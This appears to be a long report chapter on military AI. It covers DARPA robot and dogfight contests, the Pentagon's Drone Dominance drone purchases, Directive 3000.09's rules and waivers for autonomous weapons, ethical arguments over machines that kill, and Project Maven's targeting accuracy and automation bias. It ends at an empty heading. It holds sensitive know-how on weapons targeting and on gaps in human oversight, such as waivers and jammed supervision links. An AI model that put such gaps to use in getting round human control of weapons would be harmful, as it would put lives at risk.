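
Three robots completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took just under 45 minutes. It had wheels on its knees and could kneel and roll, which let it avoid much of the risk of walking. Many others fell over, some while opening a door. The finals showed that a robot could carry out a series of ordinary physical jobs with patchy human guidance, but a healthy person could have done them much faster.

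### The AI fighter pilot

DARPA turned to combat with the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020. Eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to get behind the other and fire. The winner, a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, trained its software by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The software fought repeatedly in simulation, and training strengthened the choices that scored well. Heron said it had run at least four billion simulations.

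In the final event, Heron's program beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five rounds to none in a simulator. But the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no real sensor does, and both sides had only guns. The program also got many of its shots by flying straight at the pilot and firing, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. Even with no pilot aboard, a collision could destroy the aircraft.

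DARPA then tried the approach in the air with the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had altered so that a computer could fly it while safety pilots sat on board. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights. In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to take over. DARPA did not say which aircraft won.

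These flights are much better evidence than the simulator results. They show that software trained by trial and error can maneuver a real fighter near another aircraft without breaking safety rules. The software did not have to tell an enemy from an airliner, because both sides knew whom they were fighting, and nobody fired a live weapon. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and told the Associated Press afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons, but the tests provide very little evidence about its ability to make that decision.

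### Contests for orders

Unlike the earlier contests, those of 2026 reward winners with Pentagon purchases. The Pentagon is holding four competitions for small one-way attack drones under its $1.1 billion Drone Dominance program. Owen West, testifying for the Pentagon before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), said that prices should fall and volumes rise with each round, while winning firms work with frontline test units to improve their drones in weekly or monthly cycles.

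The first round, "Gauntlet I", ran at Fort Benning, Georgia, from 18 February into early March. The Pentagon invited 25 manufacturers to compete for about $150 million in orders for 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each, according to Flying's *25 Manufacturers to Compete in Pentagon’s $150M Drone Dominance ‘Gauntlet’*. Military operators flew the drones in combat scenarios after only two hours of training on each one, so a drone that was hard to learn to fly would score badly.

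Of the eleven winning firms, Skycutter, a London company with a Ukrainian partner, scored highest, with 99.3 points out of 100. Neros, from California, came second with 87.5, and six of the eleven scored only between 70 and 73, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes Skycutter's lead to a glass fiber up to 20 kilometers long that unrolls behind the drone and carries its video and commands. Jammers cannot interrupt a signal inside the fiber, so the pilot can stay in control until impact and the drone needs no autonomy to resist jamming, but the fiber can break.

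Travis Metz, who manages the program, told senators that the scores were "a snapshot of how the invited vendors performed" in the chosen scenarios. The round tested factories as well as aircraft, and the factories did worse. Early in June, Tech Times reported that the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones rather than 30,000 and that only Neros had shipped its full order, of 2,400. The third-place firm still had no contract. Less than two weeks later, a Pentagon release reprinted by Alaska Native News, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), put the orders at 30,000. The two figures may describe different dates or different stages of contracting. Deliveries were slow, and *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that component shortages were holding them up by August.

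The second round was harder. In June, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifier in Michigan. Those that qualified went to Fort Carson, Colorado, in August, and each had to deliver 120 drones with warheads within about five weeks. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* describes two kinds of mission: finding and hitting a target from 15 kilometers away, and attacking at close quarters. Operators repeated part of each run in the dark, and on separate courses the drones faced jamming and live fire. The scores also took into account the operators' opinions and each firm's manufacturing. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon picked the top five in each category and plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them. Terrill (2026) reported in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead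 in Pentagon’s drone competition* that those two companies scored highest.

An order is a stronger incentive than a prize because a firm can borrow against it to build a factory. Orders also make failure more serious, because soldiers will carry a badly chosen drone into a war, whereas a car stuck in the Mojave embarrassed a university team.

### From the contests into cars and weapons

The desert races did more for civilian driving than for the Army. DARPA claims that the races created the community of researchers behind driverless cars, and the entrants' careers support this. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Anthony Levandowski, another of the project's first engineers,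 had entered the 2004 contest with a motorcycle that balanced itself.

Team DAD, from Morgan Hill, California, entered the 2005 race with a spinning set of 64 lasers that scanned in every direction. DARPA recorded that the team was looking for military customers. Its founders' company, Velodyne, instead sold the device to other teams for the 2007 race and then to much of the driverless car industry.

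The military benefited less from the races than civilian companies did, and more slowly. Oshkosh, a truck maker whose entry finished the 2005 desert race on its second day, put its technology into a supply truck that it showed to the Army three months later. Oshkosh now also builds the cabless truck from which the Marine Corps launches antiship missiles, although it is unclear how much of that truck's technology came from the race. The same research may have paid off for taxis first because a civilian car can follow mapped roads and stop when its software cannot interpret a situation, while an army truck may have no road to follow and can be destroyed if it stops under fire.

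Shield AI, a California company that builds military drones, bought Heron Systems, which developed the AI pilot, in 2021. The Air Force has since chosen Shield AI's software to fly one of its first two types of collaborative combat aircraft. Software from a contest that began in a simulator may therefore fly armed jets, though it would not decide when they fire.

### Do the contests recruit researchers for war?

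Opponents of military robotics say such contests draw civilian researchers into arms work by presenting it as sport or rescue. DARPA's own documents support part of this charge, that the agency wanted to recruit outsiders. One aim of the 2004 race was to enlist "innovators that would not normally work on a DoD problem", and DARPA later told Congress that its managers were receiving proposals from many people who had never done business with the agency.

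The Robotics Challenge is the clearest case of a contest that drew researchers into accepting military funding. Two roboticists left the University of Tokyo, which did not allow military research, and founded a company, Schaft, so that they could compete with DARPA's money. Their robot won the trials in 2013, but Google bought the company that year and withdrew it from the finals, and Schaft never built a weapon. In 2018, more than 50 AI researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, which had won the finals in Schaft's absence, over a laboratory it had opened with a South Korean arms maker. The contest did not cause that partnership. The researchers called off the boycott after KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control.

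Nobody seems to have counted how many entrants later worked on weapons, so the evidence for the charge is individual cases like these. The best-known entrants in the contests up to 2015 went instead into driverless taxis, car companies and laboratories. Some of that work would probably have happened without DARPA, but the sudden improvement between 2004 and 2005 suggests that the races at least made it happen sooner. The rescue robot contest seems to have been less successful, since no fire brigade uses a humanoid robot.

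The defense doesn't apply to the later contests. AlphaDogfight was a combat exercise from the start, and the military uses the Gauntlets to buy weapons. But the entrants know what they are making. Most of the first Gauntlet's winners are young companies, and several set out to supply the military. The objection to these contests is to the weapons themselves, not to any hidden purpose.

Civilian work now reaches weapons even without competitions to attract it. Auterion, which came fifth in the first Gauntlet, grew out of an open-source autopilot that its co-founder Lorenz Meier began as a student in Zurich. Hobbyists and survey companies around the world use the autopilot to fly their drones. Researchers who object to arms work can stay out of a Pentagon competition, but they cannot stop a weapons maker from using code they have already published.

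## The Pentagon's first rules on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2023

On 21 November 2012, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's first rules for weapons that choose their own targets. No other country had a public policy on such weapons at the time. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still in force when the White House ordered another update in June 2026.

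### What the Pentagon feared

Parts of the military were pressing for more autonomy at the time. In 2009 the Air Force published a plan that looked ahead to 2047. The Air Force expected AI to let aircraft "make combat decisions" without necessarily needing a person, while people watched and could override them, according to Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009). In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, urged the Pentagon to use autonomy "more aggressively", according to FAS, a science policy group in Washington.

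The officials who drafted the directive worried that weapons could fail. The causes they listed included jamming, decoys, coding errors, cyberattacks, tampering in factories and operators who misunderstood the machine. Any of these could lead to what they called an "unintended engagement", an attack that hits people or things the operators did not mean to hit. The officials also feared that an enemy could take control of a weapon.

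The Department of Defense's 2012 text barred an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle with a semi-autonomous weapon from picking new targets on its own if it lost its radio link. The 2023 text no longer contains that provision. This may matter little, since a drone meant to pick new targets after losing its link counts as an autonomous weapon and comes under the rules for those. But the 2012 provision gave engineers an explicit prohibition.

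Critics were already asking whether a machine ought to kill people at all, a question separate from these fears. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the directive came out two days after the group and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban. Gubrud's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) called the directive "a stony rejection" of that idea, though two days was far too short for the Pentagon to have written it as a reply.

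Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, thought people read too much into the directive. He argued in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that it mostly described the weapons of 2012. He said it let autonomous weapons use non-lethal force, such as jamming, against equipment because the Pentagon already owned a decoy that jammed radars. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting group, said in the same article that the directive set out a review process but did not settle how much control people should keep.

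### What the rules cover

The 2023 rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons throughout the Pentagon, from design to use in war. They leave out cyber weapons, unarmed drones, unguided bombs and shells, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire. The fiber-optic drone that won the first Gauntlet is probably outside the rules because its pilot steers it until impact. The rules also leave out mines, although a mine kills whoever sets it off without anyone choosing that person. Separate policies and treaties cover them.

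The directive does not bind other parts of the government. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not cover the CIA, which carried out many of the drone strikes in Pakistan, and that police and border agencies have no equivalent policy.

The directive also does not restrict experiments or prototypes, Horowitz wrote in 2025, so a laboratory can build and test an autonomous weapon for years before any senior official has to approve it. In 2023 the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft and the Navy's uncrewed ships were still at the experimental or prototype stage, according to Breaking Defense.

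Weapons covered by the Pentagon's rules must meet other requirements besides the standard of human judgment. Testers must try them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Each weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or seek an operator's input. The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that roams without limits of time and place.

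### A robot that shoots down drones

Suppose the Army uses tracked robots to carry ammunition to the front line. Small attack drones keep destroying them, so engineers give each robot a machine gun, a radar and software that detects incoming drones and fires at them. A soldier a few miles away watches a video feed and can switch the gun off.

The robot is an autonomous weapon because its gun attacks drones that nobody has selected. It is also operator-supervised, because the soldier can stop it. An autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials unless an exemption applies, and the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) includes a one-page flow chart for determining whether a weapon needs this approval.

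Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt, as are autonomous weapons that only jam equipment or otherwise interfere with it non-lethally. Neither exemption fits a machine gun. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they attack equipment rather than people and protect a staffed base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. That exemption covers the Phalanx guns on Navy ships but not the robot, which has nobody aboard.

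In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend an uncrewed vehicle, which describes the robot exactly. The Army can therefore develop the robot and send it to war without the senior approval that the 2012 rules would have required. Scharre also noticed that the new exemption lacks the condition about fast or massed attacks. The robot may therefore shoot at a single slow drone that the soldier had plenty of time to deal with.

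The Army still has to test the robot and have lawyers review it. Officials must also record why it is exempt from senior review, once before development and once before fielding. Scharre says that until 2023 nobody buying a weapon had to ask whether it needed senior review.

The exemption could apply broadly. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as "defending" it. A supply robot that wandered near enemy tanks could fight them. The robot is not allowed to target people, but the exemption does not require the tanks to be uncrewed.

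Supervision may also give operators less control than the term suggests. If the enemy jams the link, the soldier cannot stop the gun, yet the robot still counts as operator-supervised because of its design. Breaking Defense describes the same problem for air defenses at bases, which since 2023 can be exempt even when they are far from their supervisors. A network failure could let such a weapon fire unsupervised.

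### Two reviews and a waiver

If the Army wants the robot to go ahead of its troops and shoot enemy soldiers, the robot has to pass two senior reviews, because no exemption covers autonomous weapons that target people with lethal force. The Department of Defense's 2023 text lists 14 requirements, seven for each review, up from 11 in 2012. The table gives the main ones.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
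|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it in the way the Army plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise it |
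| Safety | The design limits failures, hacking and tampering | The safeguards are in place, and someone monitors the weapon for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Results of those tests, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the first review, the Army would also have to explain how the robot's way of picking targets accounts for people it should not shoot, such as a farmer or a wounded soldier. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners helps the three officials but does not make the decision.

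Approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. If the Army later changes the software, targets or setting so much that the robot falls outside that approval, for example by moving it from open desert into a city, the robot must go through both reviews again. CSIS had warned in 2022 that a new review for every software update could become an "insurmountable" barrier, because engineers must retrain machine learning software whenever conditions change. The 2023 wording avoids this by requiring a new review only when the difference is substantial, but it does not define "substantial".

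The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 rules, the three reviewing officials had to request the waiver together, and it could not remove the legal review. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request it, and the rules no longer exclude the legal review from the waiver. Lawyers would still have to examine the robot, because another paragraph requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. But the directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for a waiver or require the Pentagon to announce one. In a war, when the Army would most want the robot, a single official could exempt it from the senior review.

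### A process nobody was known to have used

The Pentagon could approve even a robot that hunts people. The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Horowitz told reporters in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. No one would have to approve each shot, because a commander's informed decision to deploy the robot can meet the standard of human judgment. Horowitz thinks such a robot would have trouble winning approval, since it is much easier to show that software can recognize ships or planes than that it can identify combatants.

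Colonel Pelini thought the rules required a human to authorize attacks. CSIS found much the same mistake in a 2021 remark by General Mike Murray, the four-star head of Army Futures Command.

The confusion may help explain why there is no public record of anyone using the process in its first decade. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Asked again in January 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. CSIS took the lack of applicants as evidence that the review was demanding. But offices may just as well not have known where to apply, which Scharre says was unclear until 2023, or no program may have left the research stage. A deputy secretary may also have waived the review for a weapon. The evidence does not show which explanation is right, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether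 the review would stop a bad weapon.

Observers also disagreed about whether the 2023 revision had made the rules tougher. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, saw it as a road map to approval, with a flow chart. The 2012 rules required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the new text requires only "sufficient confidence", a phrase it uses six times. The revision is stricter in its limit on area, its attention to people who are not targets, and its inclusion of the AI principles that Pentagon officials adopted in 2020. Klare thinks the rules became both stricter and easier to satisfy, which seems right, because a clear list of requirements helps careful programs as well as those that want to do only the minimum needed for approval.

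The directive's revised definition of an unintended engagement, like the old one, includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". Human Rights Watch was therefore wrong to argue that it covers only attacks on the wrong target and no longer covers other unintended harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure near the intended target. The group's objection to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is stronger, because the directive does not define it. In practice, three officials decide what is appropriate for a weapon under senior review. For an exempt weapon, such as the robot that shoots down drones, the service that wants the weapon decides.

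### Can a machine tell whom it may kill?

*Losing Humanity* used two rules from the law of war to argue for a ban. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

Human Rights Watch argued that distinguishing civilians from fighters often depends on understanding what people intend, especially where fighters wear no uniform. It imagined a mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier might recognize a frightened mother and children at play, while a robot might classify them as two armed people and a third charging toward it. Judging proportionality seemed even harder, because the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would do in the circumstances, and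 nobody can program a robot in advance for every circumstance.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech had already made the opposite case in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which grew out of research for the Army. He cited a 2006 Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Arkin argued that fear, anger and the wish for revenge cause many such abuses, and that a robot has none of them. It can hold its fire until it is sure, even if waiting gets it destroyed. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the law of war and block those that broke it. He thought that robots, though imperfect, could eventually do better than soldiers in narrow missions, and he later supported a moratorium until they could.

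The two sides disagree about whether a machine in a given setting would wrongly kill more people than soldiers would. This is a factual question, and a trial could partly settle it. Soldiers and robots would face the same staged situations, with actors playing fighters, civilians and people trying to surrender, and judges would count the mistakes. The trial would then have to be repeated with opponents who knew how the software worked, because an enemy who learned that robots spare anyone with raised hands would raise his hands to avoid being shot. No such comparison seems to have been published. Even a good result would apply only to similar settings, since a robot that did well against ships at sea might do badly in a town.

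Arkin's account of human error fits an infantryman under fire better than the crew of a remotely piloted drone. The team behind the 2021 Kabul strike was in no danger, and its mistake came from what it expected to see. Arkin thought machines would be less likely to ignore contradictory evidence, but software can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

Emotions can also restrain soldiers. *Losing Humanity* pointed out that compassion stops some of them from killing and that troops have refused to fire on their own people. This is a factual claim too, but it would be very hard to test by experiment, so the evidence has to come from the history of massacres and mutinies.

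Proportionality is only partly a factual matter, since two commanders who have all the facts may still disagree about how to weigh civilian lives. Researchers could give the same cases to experienced commanders, military lawyers and a program, and check whether the program's answers fell within the human range. If they did, the test would show only that the program judged as people do, and people may not weigh civilian lives correctly.

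### Who answers for a mistake?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would be wrong to use even if they worked well most of the time. His argument, now known as the responsibility gap, is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths. If a robot that makes its own choices bombed soldiers who had surrendered, it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not have predicted the robot's choices and may have warned that this could happen, or the commander, who did not choose the target or control the machine. Punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Since nobody could fairly be blamed, Sparrow concluded that the weapon should not be used.

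Under the Pentagon's rules, whoever authorizes or operates the weapon must take "appropriate care" and remains responsible. A commander who sends a robot into a crowded market after tests in an empty desert is therefore to blame for what follows. The rules don't settle who is to blame when everyone took reasonable care and the robot still did something nobody could have foreseen.

How often that would happen is an empirical question. If tests predict a weapon's behavior well, and the weapon stays within a set time and area, the commander who releases it knows roughly what it will do and can answer for it. Software that keeps learning after its tests would be much harder to answer for. Sparrow was writing about highly independent machines like that, so his argument has little force against a missile that homes in on radars.

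The other half of his argument is the moral claim that a wrongful death for which nobody can be blamed is enough to rule out a weapon. Tests cannot settle that claim. Armies already accept such deaths when a bomb's guidance fails, and the Air Force's investigator found no crime in the Kabul strike, although people had made every decision. Defenders of autonomous weapons can cite these cases as evidence that the gap in responsibility is not new. Critics can reply that responsibility is already too weak and that machines would give everyone involved another excuse.

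### The objection from dignity

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if Arkin is right about their accuracy. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. A human deciding whether to kill can grasp what it means to end a life and can choose mercy, while a machine only processes the person as data. On this view, the victim suffers a wrong beyond the death itself, because nobody considered whether he should die.

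The usual reply is that people in war rarely get that consideration. An artillery crew firing at coordinates miles away knows nothing about the people there, and it is hard to see how killing them with a shell respects their dignity more than killing them with a robot does. The officials behind signature strikes did look at the people they killed, but they mainly considered a pattern of behavior. Heyns's supporters can answer that a person still decided to attack in each of those cases and could have decided otherwise. But a person also decides to send out a robot, so the dispute is about how close that decision must be to the death.

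Surveys could show how many people find autonomous weapons repugnant, which matters politically, but no survey or experiment can show whether the feeling is justified. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called weapons that target and attack human beings by themselves "morally repugnant", and campaigners for a treaty want to ban them. Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons that attack only equipment could remain legal under meaningful human control. The dignity objection therefore applies fully to robots that hunt soldiers but hardly at all to robots that shoot down drones. The Pentagon could approve a robot that hunts soldiers after two reviews, or without either review if it granted a waiver.

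## Image recognition in military targeting, 2017 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so software that only suggests targets to a person needs no senior review. If an officer picks a building from a list drawn up by software and orders a strike on it, the missile counts as semi-autonomous. The main American software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to analyze drone video. By September 2026 every combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations in a region or in a field such as special operations) used it. The Pentagon was also extending it to logistics and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

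### Too much video

Predator and Reaper drones filmed far more video than anyone could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, describes five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

On 26 April 2017, Robert Work set up a team to help analysts with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, or to automate their work. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told the team to label data, buy or write algorithms, and fit them into existing systems in 90-day "sprints". The team began with 38 classes of objects, according to a Department of Defense article from 2017.

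Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, intended it to be used for choosing targets, although the memo does not mention this. He wanted a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, get its coordinates and attack that location. His own team disagreed about this aim.

The military had deployed Maven in Somalia by the end of 2017. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites.

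### The protest at Google

Google supplied some of Maven's algorithms, and in 2018 many of its employees found out. More than 3,000 signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war", according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

The protest mainly shifted the work to other companies. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Cukor, who had hoped Google would build his map, turned to Palantir, a data analysis company whose Pentagon business had seemed to be shrinking. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. Google dropped its promise less than seven years after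 making it, and in 2026 it was among the companies that accepted military uses of AI that Anthropic had resisted.

One member of the Maven team blamed the protest for the Kabul strike of August 2021, claiming that the ten people killed would have lived if opponents had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. A detector might have drawn attention to the child in the video, but it probably would not have corrected the analysts' mistakes about whose car it was and what was in it.

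### How a detector works

A detector is a program that finds certain kinds of objects in an image. To build one, engineers collect pictures, and people draw a box around each tank or truck and label it. The program is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn an image's pixels into guesses. Its guesses are poor at first. Training repeatedly compares them with the human labels and adjusts the numbers to make the error slightly smaller. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Engineers then test the program on pictures not used in training.

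A trained detector draws its own boxes and gives each one a label and a confidence score. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software shows only the boxes that score above it. Lowering the threshold finds more of the real launchers but also flags more ordinary trucks, and raising it does the reverse. Better training reduces both missed launchers and false alarms.

Maven's detector draws a box around an object in a video frame, but the box does not show where the object is on the ground. The Maven team therefore paired the detector with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates the object's coordinates and shows it on a map, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Software can then compare the detection with what other sensors have picked up in the same place, a process called fusion. If a camera detects a large truck and an aircraft picks up a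 missile radar from the same spot, the truck is more likely to be part of an air defense battery. Maven now takes in about 179 data feeds, including satellite images and intercepted signals, according to Manson.

### From detections to a list of targets

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned Maven into a targeting system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

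*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the exercises from a Georgetown University research center, describes the targeting sequence. The software highlights images for intelligence analysts, who identify the objects and their exact locations. The staff then remove anything they may not lawfully attack, rank the remaining targets and assign each to a unit that can hit it. The software sends the request up the chain of command for approval and then to the firing unit. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage. Staff used to do most of this by hand.

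Probasco reports that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Her sources were mostly people who had worked on the system. Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions not to attack. That is one every 3.6 seconds, so 20 people who split the decisions evenly and did nothing else would each have 72 seconds per decision.

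The corps used Maven at scale after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It sent Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets, which it called "points of interest" to avoid appearing to fight the war itself. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, later agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system, although it is not one under the Pentagon's definitions.

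### How often Maven is right

Published accuracy figures for Maven vary widely. Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, reported that about a week into the first combat trials, Maven identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true, because "accuracy" may mean the share of real objects that a detector finds or the share of its detections that are real.

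In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%, according to Air Force Times. These percentages alone do not show how often Maven or the analysts raised false alarms, or how many more images the software could check in the same time.

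Image recognition algorithms do worse when a battlefield looks different from their training images. Early in the war in Ukraine, they had trouble with snow-covered ground and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Before that, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty yellow ground. Engineers can fix this by gathering new pictures and retraining the algorithms, which they did overnight in Ukraine. But unless they have suitable pictures in advance, a detector will be least accurate in the first days of a war in a new place.

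The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy test of Maven, and image recognition has improved greatly since 2024. Other evidence suggests that recognizing targets on the battlefield is still hard. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Engineers also tried to put Maven's algorithms on American drones, using pictures of Chinese warships. The algorithms sometimes recognized a Chinese destroyer, Manson says, but late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone hampered the effort.

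### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms if the objects it looks for are rare. Suppose it scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers and the rest are trucks, buses and tractors. If it flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are real.

The general formula is:

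share of alarms that are real = (hit rate × share of launchers) ÷ (hit rate × share of launchers + false alarm rate × share of other vehicles)

With the numbers above, the share of alarms that are real is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. It is this low mainly because launchers make up a small share of the vehicles, which statisticians call a low base rate. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same detector would flag 4,500 launchers and 250 other vehicles, and about 95% of its alarms would be real. A detector that works well against a column of armor may therefore give mostly false alarms in a city, where few vehicles are targets.

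Fusion helps by adding a separate check. If a second type of sensor with the same error rates must also flag a vehicle, 81 launchers and about 25 other vehicles remain, so roughly three-quarters of the alarms are real. However, the system now misses 19 launchers instead of 10. Fusion works this well only if the sensors' errors are independent. A good decoy may fool both sensors, and a wrong entry in a shared database misleads everyone who relies on it.

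Suppose analysts review all 585 alarms as a further check, keeping the 90 real ones and rejecting nine out of ten of the false ones. About 50 ordinary vehicles would remain, making up more than a third of the list. The list's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often tired analysts accept false alarms.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, each person looked at ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 10 seconds, or 7 in the harder rounds, to say whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether it came from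 an AI or a human analyst. They described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

When the advice came from an AI, participants with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits. A changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, since many of the suggestions were right. When the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, participants changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI.

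Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted mistakes, but only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and civilians 18%, after adjustments for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds. The cadets also responded to what the experimenters told them about testing, while the young civilians hardly did.

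The result is encouraging for the Army, but it doesn't show that training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians. They are also students rather than targeting officers, and they didn't work through hundreds of targets in a shift. Officers may also trust real systems more, since someone who has accepted a few hundred correct suggestions has good reason to accept the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more such mistakes when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

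One officer Manson interviewed described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept." She argues in GZERO Media (2026) that commanders still make the final decision, but that the steps before it now move so fast that staff are losing the ability to cross-check them. In early 2026 the Army was preparing a standard eight-hour course for Maven's operators (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault may also lie higher up, if standing procedures call for more trust in the software than its accuracy justifies.

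### Has it spared civilians?

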